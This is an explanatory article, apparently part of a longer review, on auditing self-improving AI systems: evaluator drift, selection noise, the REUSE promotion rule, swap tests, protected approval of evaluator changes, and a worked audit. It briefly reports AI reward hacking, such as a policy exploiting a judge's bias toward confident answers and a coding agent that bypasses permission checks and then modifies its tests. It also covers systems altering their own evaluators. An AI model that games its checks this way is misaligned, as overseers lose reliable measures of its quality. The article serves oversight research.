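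A judge can also change while a system is running, so a falling score could come from either the judge or the policy. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) separated the two by having the current judge regrade a fixed set of human-labelled answers. With 200 answers and one regrading for every five new items, this detected a real change of judge in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 answers and one regrading for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 7% of runs on each dataset. The statistical test has to allow for repeated checking. On the first dataset, an ordinary significance test repeated after every observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

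### Improvements that come from selection alone

A system that tries many changes and keeps those that score highest can appear to improve even when the evaluator is unbiased. In their October 2026 census, Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated the size of this effect in a "null loop", where every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system and scores differ only through noise.

The loop accepts a proposal if it scores higher than everything before it. The first proposal has a 1/2 chance of beating the starting system, the second has a 1/3 chance of being the best of three, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes after 99 proposals is therefore

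1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

A loop could record four improvements without any real improvement. If the noise is normally distributed, the final score exceeds the starting score by 2.5 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 2 points, that is an apparent gain of 5 points.

The calculation assumes independent noise. When the system tests every candidate on the same questions, a lucky question may help all of them equally, and the loop accepts fewer worthless changes. To measure the effect in a particular system, the developer can run the same loop with shuffled feedback or proposals that can't help.

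In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system called AIDE² rewrote a research agent's code for eight days. It accepted 7 of 99 proposals, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four changes. Under the null-loop assumptions, 99 worthless proposals would produce seven or more acceptances a little over 10% of the time, so the count is weak evidence of improvement. There is better evidence from four benchmarks not used in selection. The final agent beat the original on all four, and matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

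### A promotion rule for a reused test set

The usual protection against false improvements is a separate test set, but this protection weakens each time the system uses the set. If the system sees the test score for one proposed change and uses it to adapt the next, later proposals may exploit peculiarities of the test questions. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a rule called REUSE to control this problem.

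In each round, the system uses separate development data to propose K changes, and REUSE compares each with the current version on the same n test tasks. REUSE reports back only which change it promoted, if any, and no scores or per-task results.

For pass/fail tasks, the comparison counts only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. If the new version is no better, it should win at most half of these on average. If it wins 40 and loses 20, the result is significant at the usual 5% level, because a version that was no better would do this well only about 0.7% of the time.

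REUSE is stricter because promotion decisions also reveal something about the test set. In round t, after p earlier promotions, there are C(t − 1, p) · K^p possible histories of decisions. REUSE divides its total error allowance α among all of them, so each comparison gets

δ = α / [ t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) ]

With α = 5% and eight candidates, δ is 0.16% in the first round, so the 40–20 result would fail. If the test set is a fresh random sample and influences the search only through the decisions, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the whole run is a real improvement.

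The guarantee becomes more expensive as the run continues. If two versions get different results on a fraction d of tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

√( 2d · ln(2/δ) / n )

With 2,000 tasks and d = 10%, this is 2.7 percentage points in round 1 and 6.9 points by round 100, after five promotions. With 10,000 tasks, the figures would be 1.2 and 3.1 points.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest types. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 30 times with each size of test set. With 2,000 test examples, up to 20.7% of promotions under other rules were false, as measured on 50,000 examples that no method used. REUSE made about 96 promotions, none of them false. Its final gain was 7.02 points, compared with 7.04 for the best competitor.

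A simpler correction that divided the error allowance equally among all possible comparisons also produced no false promotions, but it gained only 2.35 points. The experiment therefore shows that REUSE can be reliable without giving up much progress, but it does not show that accounting for decision histories prevented the errors. The task was much simpler than training a language model.

### When the auditor shares the judge's bias

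REUSE guarantees a higher expected score, but not higher quality. If the evaluator overrates confident answers, REUSE can correctly certify that a policy will earn higher scores by becoming more confident. Using new questions doesn't fix this if the same kind of evaluator grades the answers.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe this problem with a simple model. Let b be the training judge's bias in favour of a system, and λ the extent to which the auditor shares it. If the auditor's other errors average zero, then

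expected audited gain = true gain + λ · (change in b)

The auditor's errors are unrelated to the bias when λ = 0, and the auditor fully shares the bias when λ = 1. If training raises true quality by 2 points and the bias by 10, an auditor with λ = 0.5 will report an average gain of 7 points.

Zhou's self-judging experiment gives rough estimates of λ in practice. Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, and those increases were entirely bias. Dividing each of the other judges' increases by the original judge's gives a λ of about 0.4 for the Llama judge, 0.7 for the Gemma judge and 0.8 for the larger Qwen judge. These values are approximate because the original judge's figure comes from a smaller sample.

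To estimate λ, the developer needs a reference whose errors have a different source. For code or mathematics, this could be a program that checks the relevant property. For open-ended answers, it could be a fixed set of labelled examples or a panel of experts whose agreement has been measured. The reference must cover answers produced after optimisation.

### Swap tests for improvers and evaluators

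Better systems don't prove that the procedure for improving them has become better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two systems that both score zero. Any improver would raise the first system's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If an early improver works on the first system and a later one on the second, the later improver will appear far more effective, even though both improvers are equally good.

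A swap test removes this confusion by giving both improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then auditing the results. Han and colleagues recommend freezing both improvers before the comparison and repeating it with several starting systems. They would also require the new improver to produce a positive gain, since an improver can beat its predecessor just by doing less damage.

Freezing has to cover everything the improver has learned. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) explains that this may mean restoring an earlier model checkpoint, an earlier memory or earlier versions of code and prompts. The underlying model, tools and budget should stay the same. Otherwise, a new improver might outperform the earlier one because it has more stored experience or a stronger model.

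Such tests are expensive and can be inconclusive. Srikanth and colleagues compared the agent their system had discovered by step 47 with the engineers' agent, using each to improve the same starting system in three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. With so few runs, they couldn't tell which was the better improver. The result was clearer for MetaRSI, a self-improving system described in the census. Its updated improver produced a gain of 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 from the original.

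The same design can test a retrained reward model. The developer trains copies of one starting policy against the old and new reward models, using the same prompts and number of steps, and grades both policies with an outside reference. If the policy trained against the new reward model does better in repeated runs, the new reward model is probably the reason.

### Approval and recovery

A system that changes its own evaluator may propose revisions but shouldn't be able to approve them. Gong and colleagues argue that approval must stay with an authority that the proposed revision can't modify or replace. A second model isn't enough if the system can rewrite that model's instructions. The system could submit the revision to a protected folder, and a person or separate program with exclusive write access to the evaluator could install it after testing.

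Even a well-meant change needs this treatment. One of Srikanth and colleagues' tasks had a faulty scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible, but the same solution could then earn a higher grade, so part of any rise in scores on that task may have come from the patch. Under the rule proposed here, a person would have approved the repair and regraded the earlier agents.

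An approver should also look for losses that an average can hide. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study systems that rewrite the prompts and code around an unchanging language model. They divide the effect of an update between tasks that the current version fails and tasks that it already does well, and prove that

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) · D

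where L is the contribution from failed tasks, Z is the current failure rate and D is the average size of the change on successful tasks. Suppose the system fails 40% of tasks and an update contributes 6 points by fixing some of them. If results on successful tasks change by 5 points on average, the overall gain is at least 6 − 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. If they change by 12 points, the bound is −1.2, and the approver can't rule out a net loss. Their full rule also allows for sampling error and requires fresh reference data after each adopted update.

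If a lenient evaluator has already chosen training data for the policy, restoring the previous evaluator leaves the damage in the policy's weights. To make recovery possible, the developer therefore has to save the policy, evaluator, reference policy, prompts and scores together, and record which later versions depend on each change. The developer should rehearse the recovery to confirm that the restored system gives stored answers their original scores. Gong and colleagues also recommend letting the restored system continue adapting, because the same failure may return.

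### What published studies check

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often researchers carry out such tests. Of the 90 studies that called their own systems recursive self-improvement, 90% evaluated the final system in some way beyond the tasks used to develop it. Only 60% used tasks that played no part in selection, and only 22% audited two or more repeated runs of the whole procedure. In a smaller random sample that people checked more closely, 45% used such tasks and 14% audited repeated runs.

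Repeated runs matter because one successful run could be luck. They also matter for safety, since a training procedure that works once may collapse or teach the model a harmful exploit the next time. Grading one finished model repeatedly doesn't test for this. Cost probably explains much of the gap, because each repetition may involve training a model or running thousands of agent tasks.

Claims about better improvers had even less direct support. Of the 26 studies that made such a claim, 23 reported a related comparison, but only 4 gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting systems and matched budgets. The census covers only what researchers reported, so some may have run tests they didn't describe.

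Only 10 of the 90 studies reported development and audit scores for the same rounds. ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting heart recordings, shows why this comparison is useful. Over three rounds, its error rate on the feedback data fell from 39.6% to 21.3%, while its gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4. In the last round, it did worse on three of the seven benchmarks.

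### A worked audit

A hypothetical system changes its own evaluator between rounds. Its checkpoints A, B and C have pass rates of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.74 according to the evaluator used at the time. A fixed outside reference, applied to the same 400 tasks, gives 0.50, 0.58 and 0.55.

The reported score rises by 24 points from A to C, but the reference score rises by only 5. From B to C, the reported score rises by 12 points while the reference score falls by 3, so the next round should not go ahead.

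The fall could still be noise. Suppose B and C get different results on 60 of the 400 tasks, with B right on 36 and C on 24. The standard error of the difference is then 1.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −6.8 to +0.8. This doesn't establish that C is worse than B, but it clearly rules out a 12-point improvement by the reference's standard. A test with 2,000 tasks would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points and could probably show whether quality fell.

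The developer next grades every checkpoint's stored answers with every evaluator:

| Evaluator | Answers from A | Answers from B | Answers from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for A | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Used for B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Used for C | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Fixed reference | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The evaluator used for B scores C's answers at 0.66, 4 points higher than B's. The other 8 points of the reported rise come from changing the evaluator. The newest evaluator also scores A's old answers 12 points higher than the original evaluator did, so it is more lenient in general.

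A more lenient evaluator isn't necessarily less accurate, because the original evaluator may have been too strict. The newest evaluator accepts 296 of C's 400 answers and the reference accepts 220, so they disagree on at least 76. Experts should grade the answers on which the two disagree, without knowing which evaluator accepted each one. If the experts reject most of the answers that only the newest evaluator accepts, that evaluator has drifted. If the experts accept most of them, the reference needs correcting.

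One more experiment can test whether changing the evaluator harmed the policy. The developer repeats the last round several times from B, keeping B's evaluator in half the runs and letting it change in the others, then compares the results on new audit questions. If quality falls only in the runs where the evaluator changes, the change is probably responsible. If quality falls in both, probably either the policy is exploiting errors that B's evaluator already had or the training is unstable.

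We would need a swap test to find out whether the improver has become better, because none of these results would measure that. Until the developer has an explanation, B is the safer checkpoint to keep, although its score of 0.58 may be slightly inflated because it was the best of three.

### Can the reference be trusted?

A fixed reference can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, though relying on it could make a developer reject real progress. A constant error cancels out when we compare two versions, and random mistakes make differences smaller without reversing them on average. For example, if a pass/fail reference grades 10% of answers wrongly at random, a true gain of 5 points appears as 4.

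Errors that favour one version are much more serious. A reference that shares the training judge's bias can confirm a false gain, and one that penalises an unfamiliar but correct method can hide a real gain. Experts can expose both problems by grading the answers on which the evaluator and the reference disagree. This won't find errors that the evaluator and the reference share, so the experts should also grade a random sample of answers on which the two agree.

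Expert judgement may change as well. *Agentic Evolution*, a survey by Microsoft's Sico Team, reviewed nearly 100 studies from cognitive science, education and labour economics. It found converging evidence that ordinary use of AI can weaken people's ability to evaluate work independently, often without their noticing. The effect depends on the task and how people use the AI. Labellers who see a model's assessment first might gradually adopt its standard. Asking them to record their own judgement first, and including examples with known answers, would help detect this.

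Reuse causes two other problems. The first is that a system can adapt to the particular questions, which REUSE controls by restricting feedback and requiring stronger evidence. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, studies of repeatedly used image-recognition benchmarks and Kaggle competitions found less of this overfitting than worst-case theory predicts, so a reference doesn't become useless as soon as someone reuses it. But in those studies people submitted the models, and an automated system can make far more attempts.

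A reference can also stop covering the failures that matter. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that stops bypassing permission checks and learns to modify its tests instead. The old permission tests would show an improvement. The developer should add tests for the new behaviour and run them on both the current version and saved earlier ones. Keeping the old tests preserves the comparison with earlier results.

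Replacing the questions after every adopted update would avoid most wear, but it takes more work. Cai and colleagues show that verifying an improvement can become harder as a system approaches the maximum score, because the remaining gains are smaller. Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many test tasks. Once gathering the evidence would take more resources than the improvement is worth, the developer can keep the current version.
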